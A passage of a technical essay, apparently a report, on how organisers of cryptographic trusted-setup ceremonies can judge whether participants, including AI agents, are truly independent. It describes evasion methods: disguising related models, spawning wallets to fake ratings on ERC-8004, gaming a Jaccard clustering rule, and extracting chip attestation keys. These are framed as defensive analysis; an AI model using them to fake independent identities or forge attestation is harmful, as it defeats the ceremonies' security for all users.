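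| Similar answers to test questions | The same model or a similar one | The same model with different instructions |
| Matching weights | Common starting weights | Common training data, or an untested disguise |
| Scores that follow a training order | Descent from that training run | Descent from a run whose records are missing |

Suppose organisers think there is a 20% chance that two participants use related models. They run a test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. Half of the operators with related models disguise them well enough to escape the test, and it catches 95% of the rest. If the test finds a link, the chance that the models are related rises to 92%. If it finds none, the chance falls only to about 12%. If every operator with related models disguised them successfully, finding no link would leave the chance at about 20%.

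Even a perfect test of descent would not rule out other shared causes of failure. Two models with separate starting weights may have been trained on the same data or by the same developer, and one company may control both. Bara makes a similar point about evidence, noting that two sensors with no recorded connection can still be wrong together because the same environmental noise affects both.

A link shows that two models share an origin, but it doesn't show that both will fail. Organisers can still use it as a reason to require further evidence before counting the two as separate. If the tests find no links among ten participants, at most ten are independent, and there may be fewer.

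The tests also examine only the model an operator makes available. An operator could submit two unrelated sets of weights for inspection, or answer the organisers' questions with two different models, and then generate both secrets with a single hidden program. To rule this out, organisers would need evidence of which software each participant was running when it drew its secret.

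## What identity records and attestation can show

When neither a transcript nor a model shows who controls a participant, organisers have to rely on evidence from someone else, such as a registry entry, a payment, a chip's signature or a developer's account of where a model came from.

### Registering an agent

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain so that strangers can find and assess them. People from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It is still a draft, but its registries already run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026). *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents, of which only two were final.

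Registration has four steps.

1. Someone calls a function of the Identity Registry, a smart contract with one copy on each blockchain.
2. The contract creates a token and gives it the next free number. The blockchain, the contract's address and this number together identify the agent.
3. The owner links the token to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses at which other programs can reach it. The file can also list the agent's identities on other blockchains, but the registry doesn't verify them.
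4. Whoever holds the token owns the agent. The owner can appoint operators and name a wallet for payments, provided that wallet signs its consent.

If the blockchain and the contract's code can be trusted, only someone with the owner's key or permission can change an entry. But the owner is only an address, and one person can create any number of addresses. Owners can also sell their tokens, and the buyer then gets the agent's identity and its past ratings.

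*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, and one transaction registered 182 agents at once. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% owned only 12.1%. The lower share doesn't show that more people were involved, because a controller can use a new wallet for every agent.

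Counting wallets can also undercount controllers. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Anyone who counted wallets before the transfers would have attributed all of these agents to one owner.

### Naming someone responsible

Other designs tie an agent to a person or firm. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a hash of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a signed, time-limited delegation from a human accountable for the agent's actions.

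Two agents with the same model hash run the same model. Different hashes are very weak evidence that two agents behave differently, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A controller could give a thousand copies of a model a thousand different hashes without noticeably changing how they behave.

The delegation is more useful, especially if a third party confirms who the responsible human is. The usual tool is a verifiable credential, a statement that an issuer signs and anyone can check with the issuer's public key. For example, a company register might sign a statement that a certain firm is responsible for agent 17, so that people harmed by the agent's misbehavior know whom to sue.

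People who rely on this credential have to trust that the register checked the firm. Even if it did, a controller who founded ten companies can get ten valid credentials. A register that also records who owns each company would make this harder, but the controller could still pay ten acquaintances to act as owners. A credential identifies who is responsible for an agent, but that person may be acting on someone else's orders.

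### Why proof of personhood counts only people

A proof-of-personhood scheme tries to give each human exactly one credential, often without recording a name. The issuer checks something each person has only one of, such as a pair of irises, or checks that the person is present at a particular place and time.

An AI agent has nothing comparable. Its weights, instructions and keys are files, and a copy of a file works as well as the original. If an issuer gave a credential to one instance, the instance's operator could copy the credential along with everything else. Ramil and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker can duplicate a model at negligible cost. A test that only an AI could pass would not help either, because every copy would pass it.

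Organisers could instead require a personhood credential from the human behind each agent and accept only one agent per credential. This would limit someone with a thousand agents to one contribution, unless that person could borrow or buy other people's credentials. A company could also ask its 500 employees to register one agent each. All 500 credentials would be genuine, but the company would control every agent.

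Personhood credentials also reveal nothing about the software, so the people who hold them may all be running the same faulty model.

### What a deposit buys

Organisers can charge for each entry, or take a deposit and return it later. Suppose a ceremony has 1,000 entries and money earns 5% interest a year.

| Requirement for each entry | Cost of one entry | Cost of all 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
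| $10 fee | $10 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 deposit, returned after a month | $4.17 | $4,167 |
| $1,000 fee | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

A controller who wants to make all 1,000 entries has to pay the amount in the last column, and in the second case also needs $1 million to deposit. The ceremony's accounts show the total spent on entries, but they list 1,000 equal payments whether one person or 1,000 people made them.

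A high price also deters volunteers, who gain nothing from taking part, more than it deters an attacker who hopes to steal millions.

Deposits work best when the organisers can confiscate them from participants who misbehave. In a ceremony, someone who keeps a secret leaves no evidence, so the organisers wouldn't know whose deposit to take. They could instead offer each contributor's deposit to anyone who produces that contributor's secret. Separate participants who had pooled their secrets would then have a reason to betray one another, but a single controller who made all the entries would have no accomplices who could do so.

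### Ratings from strangers

ERC-8004's second registry collects ratings of agents. An early version of the standard required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The current version lets any address rate any agent except one it owns or operates. Owners can get around this rule by sending a little money to a new wallet and reviewing their agent from that wallet.

Xiong and colleagues found that a rating typically cost $0.0027 on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, and $0.055 on Ethereum. The contract accepts negative and extremely large numbers, so one rating can change a simple average to almost anything. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The standard leaves users to decide which reviewers to count. But even if they rejected every rating outside 0 to 100, one more perfect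 score would lift the typical agent's average to 90.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which address first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. Reviewers with a common funder made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing their ratings on Base would leave 86.8% of the rated agents there with no ratings.

A common funder doesn't prove that wallets have the same owner, since many strangers withdraw money from the same exchange. A careful owner can also fund each wallet from a different source. Xiong and colleagues also found that the largest groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which fits automated reviewing better than independent opinions.

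Even honest ratings would be of limited use for a ceremony, because clients can rate only work they have seen, and nobody sees whether an agent erased its secret. A controller could run twenty agents that do excellent work for a year and earn good reputations, then keep all twenty secrets.

### Discounting friends who vouch for each other

A system can give less weight to participants who get their endorsements from the same group. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes such a design at MolTrust, a company that runs a registry for AI agents. The system compares two participants by dividing the number of endorsers they share by the number who endorse at least one of them. If this ratio, called the Jaccard coefficient, is above 0.8, the system puts both participants in the same cluster.

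Suppose two agents have ten endorsers each. If they share nine, there are eleven endorsers in total and the score is 9/11, or 0.82, so the agents count as one cluster. If they share eight, the score is 8/12, or 0.67, and they count as two clusters.

A controller who knows the rule can exploit this. With twelve endorsers, they can form six pairs and have six agents each endorsed by all but a different pair. Any two of these agents share eight endorsers out of twelve, so all six count as separate clusters. The controller could then use each of the six endorsement patterns for about 17 agents, making 101 in total. If these agents also got past the registry's other filters, they would meet Kroehl's target for full operation, which is at least 101 participants in at least four clusters, with no cluster holding more than 33% of the weight.

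One of those filters penalises agents whose endorsers come from fewer than three fields, such as travel, music and commerce. Another requires two different keys to sign the record of each interaction. This stops people from forging a stranger's signature, but a controller who owns both keys can simply sign with both.

Kroehl acknowledges that the thresholds are rules of thumb and that nobody has tested them against attackers at scale. The registry held only dozens of agents and endorsements at the time. The rule can also penalise honest people, because unconnected newcomers to a small field may all get endorsements from the same few experts.

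### From measured software to a signed report

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. It can help organisers check that a participant draws its secret with the program they inspected. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

1. As the program loads into the protected memory, the hardware computes a hash of its code and initial data. This hash is called the measurement.
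2. The program asks for a report and can add a short piece of data of its own.
3. The hardware puts the measurement, the firmware version and the added data into the report, and signs it with a key that derives from a secret in the chip.
4. The recipient checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with the chip vendor's root key, then compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected.

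In a ceremony, the program could draw its secret inside the protected memory, compute the contribution, erase the secret and add a hash of the contribution to the report. A recipient who had read the program's code would then have evidence that the participant drew the secret properly and erased it, which a transcript can't provide. A report can be valid even if the program is flawed, so this evidence depends on the code being sound.

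Organisers need to know what the measurement of an AI agent covers. If the agent's program sends its questions to a model on another company's server, the report covers the program but not the model. If the program loads model weights after the measurement, it has to check their hash itself.

Two reports with the same measurement show that two participants started with the same software, and so share its faults. Different measurements are weaker evidence of variety, because changing one line of code changes the measurement. Organisers also have an incentive to reduce variety, since it's easiest to audit one program and reject every report that doesn't match it, but all participants would then depend on that audit.

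*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that ordinary attestation doesn't show which organisation manages a machine. The main systems do provide an identifier for each chip, so organisers can see whether two reports came from the same processor. A controller can avoid this check by renting ten machines.

### The attacks of 2025

Every report from a vendor's chips depends on that vendor's keys. If the vendor certified a key that belonged to no real chip, whoever held the key could sign reports about programs that never ran. An outsider who extracts a key from a real chip can do the same.

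Researchers showed in October 2025 that this was practical. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they connected a device to a server's memory and extracted Intel attestation keys from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign valid reports for software that ran without any protection. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a similar setup. They also extracted other secret keys from protected programs on AMD's servers. Battering RAM, another attack disclosed in 2025, also used a device attached to the memory.

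Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies expect data centre operators to keep attackers away from the machines. In a ceremony, however, the participant often owns the machine and is also the person who might want to cheat.

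Physical security isn't always enough either. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root attestation secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

A stolen attestation key doesn't expose the secrets of honest participants on other machines, so a ceremony with at least one such participant is still safe. But outsiders can no longer rely on attestation reports to tell honest participants from invented ones. They can limit the number of invented participants by comparing chip identifiers, because the vendor's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. An attacker can then create only one convincing participant per stolen key.

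### Vouching for the machine's owner

Since these attacks, several groups have proposed adding evidence about who manages each machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation such as a bank or cloud provider signs a certificate for the identifier of every chip it manages. The recipient of a report checks that the chip in the report matches the one in the certificate, which takes about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar method for its own chips, and AMD provides special keys to cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a joint register of chips and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each new entry.

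These certificates reduce the risk of a physical attack if the organisation guards its machines well, which the recipient has to take on trust. They identify the company that manages the hardware rather than the customer who rents it. A customer who rents machines from ten cloud companies would therefore appear under ten names, and unconnected customers of the same company would share one name.

### Records of descent

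A provenance record for a model might list its parent model, training data and later fine-tuning, with the developer's signature. If two developers name the same parent, they have admitted that their models share an ancestor, and organisers can often confirm this with the statistical tests on weights. If the records name different parents, the models may still share an ancestor that somebody left out. Publishing records on a blockchain prevents developers from deleting an entry later, but not from omitting it.

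Even a complete family tree of models would show only that they are related, not how likely they are to leak their secrets together. Bara similarly separates a record of reports' sources from a model of how strongly those sources make the reports depend on each other.

Bara also treats getting people to record sources truthfully as a separate problem from getting them to report truthfully. A rule that counts related models as one participant gives developers a reason to hide the relationship. Suppose that 30 out of 100 pairs of models share an ancestor, and that the developers of 15 of those pairs declare it. Of the 85 pairs with no declared link, 15, or 18%, are related. If organisers then exclude related models, and developers declare only three links, 27 of the remaining 97 pairs are related, or 28%. Organisers with no records would have assumed 30%, so the records are now almost useless.

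### Proving separate origins in private

Two developers may have legitimate reasons to keep their training data and weights secret, but might still want to prove to organisers that their models are unrelated. Cryptography offers some ways to try this.

Before training, each developer could draw random starting weights and publish a commitment to them, which would hide the weights but prevent the developer from changing them later. After training, each would give a zero-knowledge proof that the finished model came from training those weights on a committed list of documents. A joint computation could then compare the two lists and reveal only how many documents appear in both.

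The proof of training is the main obstacle. According to Singh, zero-knowledge proofs that a model produced a particular output are the most resource-intensive form of verification available to agents. A proof of an entire training run would have to cover far more computation.

A less demanding option is to load both models into a trusted execution environment that runs a test for related weights and publishes only the result. The developers would have to trust the chip vendor to keep their weights private, and the organisers would have to rely on the vendor to report the result correctly. The organisers would also need evidence that the models tested were the ones that later took part in the ceremony.

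Either method would prove something narrower than independence. Two models can start from separate random weights and have no training documents in common, yet both may have learned from text that a third model wrote. Comparing documents would also miss the same text in a different translation. Developers can prove that they don't share a particular item without revealing it, but somebody first has to choose which items to compare and may leave out the one that matters.

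### Who vouches for the issuer

Each of these kinds of evidence introduces a new shared point of failure. If all the participants are identified through one company register, a corrupt official could invent every firm on the list. Attestation depends in the same way on a chip vendor, and provenance records depend on whoever keeps them. If there is a 1% chance that the only issuer admits nobody but its own accomplices, the risk that no participant is honest is at least 1%, however many credentials it issues.

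Kroehl calls a version of this the oracle problem, in which whoever measures participants' independence becomes a new party that everyone has to trust. The proposed answer is to publish the data and the rule so that anyone can repeat the calculation. This prevents the registry from miscounting the clusters, but it doesn't show whether the endorsements came from different people, because everyone repeats the calculation on the same endorsements.

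Organisers can use several issuers, so that no single one could have invented all the participants, but the issuers may not be independent. Two companies that issue identity credentials may check the same government's passports, and two cloud providers may buy their processors from the same vendor. An auditor could investigate these connections, but people who rely on the audit would have to trust the auditor. Douceur's requirement of a central authority applies at each level. Someone who knows a participant personally, or who took part themselves, has evidence that doesn't depend on an issuer, but a stranger would have to trust them to rely on it.

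## Designing for less reliance on independence

Organisers can't prove that participants are independent, but they can choose participants so that more things have to go wrong before everyone fails. Pruden and Matlala (2021), writing for the standards initiative ZKProof, describe the usual aim of ceremonies as maximising the number of honest and independent contributors. Organisers who know what each participant relies on can do better by asking which participant to add next.

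### Eight participants and nine causes

Suppose that eight AI agents contribute to a ceremony. The system generator in the table is the operating system's random number generator.

| Participants | Model | Client | Random source | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A | X | System generator | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | A | X | System generator | 2 |
| 7 | B | X | System generator | 2 |
| 8 | B | Y | Dice | 3 |

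The two models, two clients, two random sources and three operators make nine possible causes of failure. We assume that if one of them fails, every participant who relies on it fails too, and we ignore all other causes for now.

| Cause | Participants it defeats |
|---|---|
| Client X | 1 to 7 |
| System generator | 1 to 7 |
| Model A | 1 to 6 |
| Operator 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Operator 2 | 5 to 7 |
| Model B | 7 and 8 |
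| Client Y, dice or operator 3 | 8 |

No single cause defeats all eight participants. The minimal cut sets are the combinations of causes that do, with no unnecessary cause included. Participant 8 fails only because of model B, client Y, the dice or operator 3. Client X and the system generator each defeat the other seven participants, so pairing either with any of the four causes that defeat participant 8 gives eight minimal cut sets. The ninth pair is model A with model B. Another seven minimal cut sets contain three causes each, such as all three operators.

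If each cause has a 1% chance of occurring and the causes are independent, a given pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. With nine pairs, the chance that everyone fails is about 0.09%. The exact figure is 0.089%, after allowing for overlaps and for the combinations of three.

Without participant 8, a failure of either client X or the system generator would be enough to make everyone fail. The chance that everyone fails would be 2.0%, about 23 times as high as with participant 8. Participant 8 helps because it relies on different things from the others, not because it is more reliable. Each of the eight relies on four things and fails 3.9% of the time.

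These figures are accurate only if the list of causes is complete. If one developer trained both models and could have given both the same fault, that fault is a single cause that would defeat everyone. If its probability were 1%, the total would rise to 1.09%. A fault in an arithmetic library used by both clients would have the same effect. A slip by participant 8 alone, such as leaving its secret in a log file, would add two more pairs of causes, one with client X and one with the system generator.

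*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) does a similar calculation for groups of AI reviewers that approve risky actions, such as deleting a database. It counts the fewest causes that could together affect enough reviewers to approve an action. For the eight participants, this number is two, because all of them have to fail. The paper proves that the number can be one for a group of any size, and that discovering another shared cause never raises it.

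They also prove that adding reviewers can't raise the number if the required number of approvals stays the same. If one faulty data source misleads three reviewers and three approvals are enough, adding a fourth reviewer with better data doesn't help. In a ceremony, though, the new participant also has to fail, so adding one well-chosen participant can raise the number from one to two.

He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. Organisers who can't tell whether models A and B have a common ancestor would then have to assume that one cause could defeat everyone. This prevents overconfidence, but few ceremonies with only AI participants would score more than one, because identity and provenance records can prove so little. Organisers could publish one result that assumes the models are related and another that assumes they are not, and let users judge which applies.

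### Assigning variety instead of hoping for it

The organisers of Zcash's 2018 ceremony let participants choose their own precautions. *Conclusion of Powers of Tau* (2018) argues that encouraging this initiative made it less likely that the same attack could compromise them all. But people often accept the default. The developer of *eth-kzg-ceremony-alt*, an alternative client for Ethereum's ceremony, expected most contributors to run the official code.

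Suppose each of eight participants has a 10% chance of choosing an unusual client and, separately, a 10% chance of choosing an unusual random source. The chance that the group includes at least one of each is only 32%. Otherwise, everyone shares a client, a random source or both. Organisers can avoid this by assigning participants different clients and random sources. The next table shows how various changes would affect the example, assuming that dice count as one method that could fail for everyone who uses it.

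| Change | Causes sufficient alone | Other sufficient pairs | Chance that everyone fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 0.089% |
| Add 1,000 participants like participant 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.089% |
| Keep only participants 1 and 8 | 0 | 16 | 0.16% |
| Participant 8 uses client X | 1 | 4 | 1.04% |
| Participant 1 uses client Y and dice | 0 | 5 | 0.051% |
| Use each combination of model, client and random source once | 0 | 3 | 0.030% |

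Participants 1 and 8 have nothing in common, so they are safer together than participants 1 to 7. The last row uses the same models, clients, random sources and operators as the original ceremony, but spreads them evenly, with no operator running more than three participants. Two faults can then affect every participant only if they are in both models, both clients or both random sources. Faults in model A and client X, for example, don't affect the participants who use model B with client Y.

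A contributor can also use two clients in turn. The documentation of *powersoftau* (2018), a client for Zcash's ceremony that shares no code with the main one, describes an option that prepares the result for another client to build on. The contributor then submits both contributions. If participant 1 added a second contribution with client Y and dice, the chance that everyone fails would drop to 0.051%, as in the table, without any new participants. The two clients should run on separate machines, or a malicious one could read the other's secret.

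Organisers also need to check what participants actually used. He and Yu designed a system that selects reviewers by their planned sources, then checks the records of their real sources before it allows the action. In the example, client Y might crash and participant 8 might finish with client X, which would make client X alone sufficient. He and Yu's system would then have to collect new votes, but a ceremony can keep the existing contributions and stay open until someone adds one with another client.

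Using different models helps little if they all rely on the same faulty evidence or software. In a simulation by He and Yu, three reviewers all had to approve an action. When they shared the same faulty evidence, they approved unsafe actions 74% of the time with one model and 73% with three. With one model and three separate sources of evidence, the figure was 0.1%. These results follow from the simulation's design, which put the fault in the evidence and left out faults common to a model, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it on real models. In a ceremony, eight different models would all fail if they used client X and it leaked their secrets.

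Switzerland's internet voting system has assigned variety of this kind. Benaloh and colleagues describe how Swiss Post generates four election keys on four machines, each running a different operating system (Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu or Windows). An attack on Windows would therefore expose only one key. But the expert teams in charge all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority, so the arrangement offers much less protection against Swiss Post itself.

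Organisers who hand out both clients also become a shared cause, because they could tamper with both. They can reduce this risk by reserving places for people who bring any client other than X that they got directly from its author.

A detailed public plan also helps attackers. Someone who has already compromised client X would know that participant 8 is the only one left to compromise. In *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, a talk about Zcash's 2016 ceremony, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd recalls keeping his setup secret even from the organiser who had invited him. Organisers could announce the rules for variety beforehand and reveal who used what only afterwards.

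### Admitting opponents

Rivals are less likely than friends to pool their secrets. The organisers of the ceremonies for Filecoin, a data-storage network, tried to include "miners with competing interests", according to Filecoin's *Trusted setup complete*.

In the example, an agreement among all three operators to pool their secrets would be a tenth cause, and it would defeat everyone. If it had a 1% chance, the total risk would rise to 1.09%. If rivalry reduced that chance to 0.01%, the total would be 0.099%. But without participant 8, the risk would be 2.0% even if the operators never colluded, and nearly all of it would come from client X and the system generator.

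Zcash's 2016 ceremony had the same weakness. In Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, the organiser, Zooko Wilcox, says he invited Todd by telling him that taking part would put him in the best position to criticise the project. But Wilcox chose the other five participants because he trusted them personally. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove to strangers that the six had not colluded and staged the whole event.

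Todd later objected that all six had run the same software. They had started their computers from copies of a DVD containing a full Linux system, with hundreds of megabytes of compiled programs that nobody could realistically inspect. The compiler had come out only the day before, and the build instructions asked for the latest stable version instead of a specific one. Anyone rebuilding the DVD later would therefore have used a different compiler and couldn't have made an exact copy. Todd concluded that the participants were not independent and that he didn't know what his own machine had done.

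Rivals can also share interests. Competing miners might all profit from a trapdoor that lets each of them create coins. A critic of the project has more reason than they do to expose an invitation to collude. Admitting a hostile critic is fairly safe, since the main danger is that the critic disrupts the ceremony.

With AI participants, the operators are the ones who need opposed interests. An operator could tell two copies of model A to distrust each other, but both would still have the same weights and might use the same client. He and Yu call differences in prompts, personas and random seeds "nominal diversity" because they don't protect against a shared cause of failure.

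### Contributing oneself

People who take part themselves don't need to trust the other participants, but they still depend on their own software and hardware. If a person joins the eight agents and uses client X, the system generator and their own computer, each with a 1% chance of failure, the chance that everyone fails drops only from 0.089% to 0.079%. In 88% of the cases in which the eight agents all fail, a fault in client X or the system generator is one of the causes, and it makes the new participant fail too. If that person instead uses a third client and separate dice, the chance falls to 0.0026%, or one in 38,000. Contributing with the default software therefore protects people against collusion, but not against the faults they share with the other participants.

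Contributors also need time to check the final parameters. Checking a single update could take 55 minutes for a fairly large program, according to the designers of the most common protocol (cited in Baghery, 2025, *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*). The designers expected coordinators and interested volunteers to do the checking, rather than every user.

An AI agent can't gain the same assurance by taking part, because it also depends on whoever runs it. The operator can read its memory, change its instructions or replace its client without its knowledge. The agent can't roll dice, so operator 3 has to roll them for participant 8 and learns the results. Participant 8's report that it erased its secret is no more reliable than operator 3. People who want an agent to contribute on their behalf should therefore run it themselves, with a client that never shows the secret to a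 model on someone else's server.

Election trustees can be in a similar position. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, in which ordinary citizens served as trustees. They were given devices with the software already installed. After use, the devices went into safes under the election administrator's control, along with copies of the trustees' keys on thumb drives. The trustees may all have been honest, but they had little power to stop a dishonest administrator. Benaloh and colleagues would like trustees to bring devices and software they chose themselves, but know of no election in which this happens.

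### What variety costs

An unusual client is often less well tested. The developer of *eth-kzg-ceremony-alt* wrote it without looking at other clients' code, to avoid being influenced by it, but warned users that nobody had audited the new client.

A client can be much less reliable than the standard one and still be useful. In the example, switching participant 8 from client Y to client X, which has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, would make the ceremony safer only if client Y's chance of a fatal flaw were above about 50%. If client Y's chance is 10%, the chance that everyone fails is 0.26% if participant 8 stays with client Y and 1.04% if they switch to client X.

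Each additional client also needs an audit. Suppose organisers can afford either to audit client X, which would reduce its chance of a fatal flaw from 1% to 0.1%, or to add client Y and audit neither. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both clients are flawed is 0.01%, so adding Y is better. But if a tenth of each client's risk comes from a mistake that both would share, such as a misreading of the specification, that chance rises to about 0.11%, and the audit is slightly better.

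AI coding agents make it easier to write another client, but that client still needs an audit. A client that leaked its secret could pass tests like those of Ron and colleagues, which checked only the programs' outputs. Organisers should also avoid having the same model write every client, because Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from one model were very similar in structure and that programs from different models differed more. If model A wrote both client X and client Y, it could repeat a mistake that compromises all eight participants.

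Some forms of variety take less work than writing a new client. Bottinelli suggests running the same code on different processor architectures, which can protect against a faulty chip but not against a mistake in the code. A simpler protocol also makes it easier to write and audit several clients. Benaloh and colleagues point out that a basic program for generating election keys takes about a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable trustee can review on the spot. A program that lets the election survive the loss of some keys is so much more complex that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing it on the spot.

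Strict requirements also reduce the number of people who can take part. According to Pruden and Matlala, Zcash's first ceremony was criticized because participation was cumbersome and limited to experts. Benaloh and colleagues warn that choosing trustees only from an elite may make the public suspicious. Figures from Wang and colleagues show that some ceremonies require a lot from contributors even without special rules.

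| Ceremony | Data per contributor | Time per contributor | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | 10.64 MB | 3 seconds | 1,114 |
| Manta | 30 MB | 10 minutes | 4,382 |
| Aleo (universal phase) | 44 GB | 9.6 hours | 146 |
| PSE's perpetual ceremony | 97 GB | 24 hours | 80 |
| DeGate | 370 GB | 14 hours | 5 |

Each project's publicity and popularity also affect these numbers. But PSE confirms that its contributors need enough technical skill to set up a large server and transfer the files, which makes it harder for doubters to protect themselves by joining.

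Organisers can set different requirements for different participants. Ethereum's ceremony had an open web page, a reserved period for unusual contributions, and grants for new clients. The Ethereum Foundation said that having as many clients as possible was the best way to keep one bug from affecting the whole ceremony. In the example, participants 1 to 7 could come from an open queue, while participant 8 would need a reserved place and perhaps a grant.

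Todd was more pessimistic. Until people can properly verify their computers and operating systems, he might prefer a setup run by one openly trusted party, so that users know whom they are relying on. In the example, any single participant fails 3.9% of the time, so the full ceremony is still much safer than relying on one participant. Organisers can address Todd's concern by publishing the list of causes and sufficient pairs along with the number of participants.

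### Limiting the damage if everyone fails

Projects that use a proof system with a trapdoor can also look for signs that someone has learned the trapdoor. After the 2016 ceremony, Electric Coin Company's Wilcox proposed changing Zcash so that anyone could measure the total number of coins in circulation. An unexplained increase would reveal counterfeiting, whether the counterfeiter had learned the trapdoor or found a flaw in the protocol.
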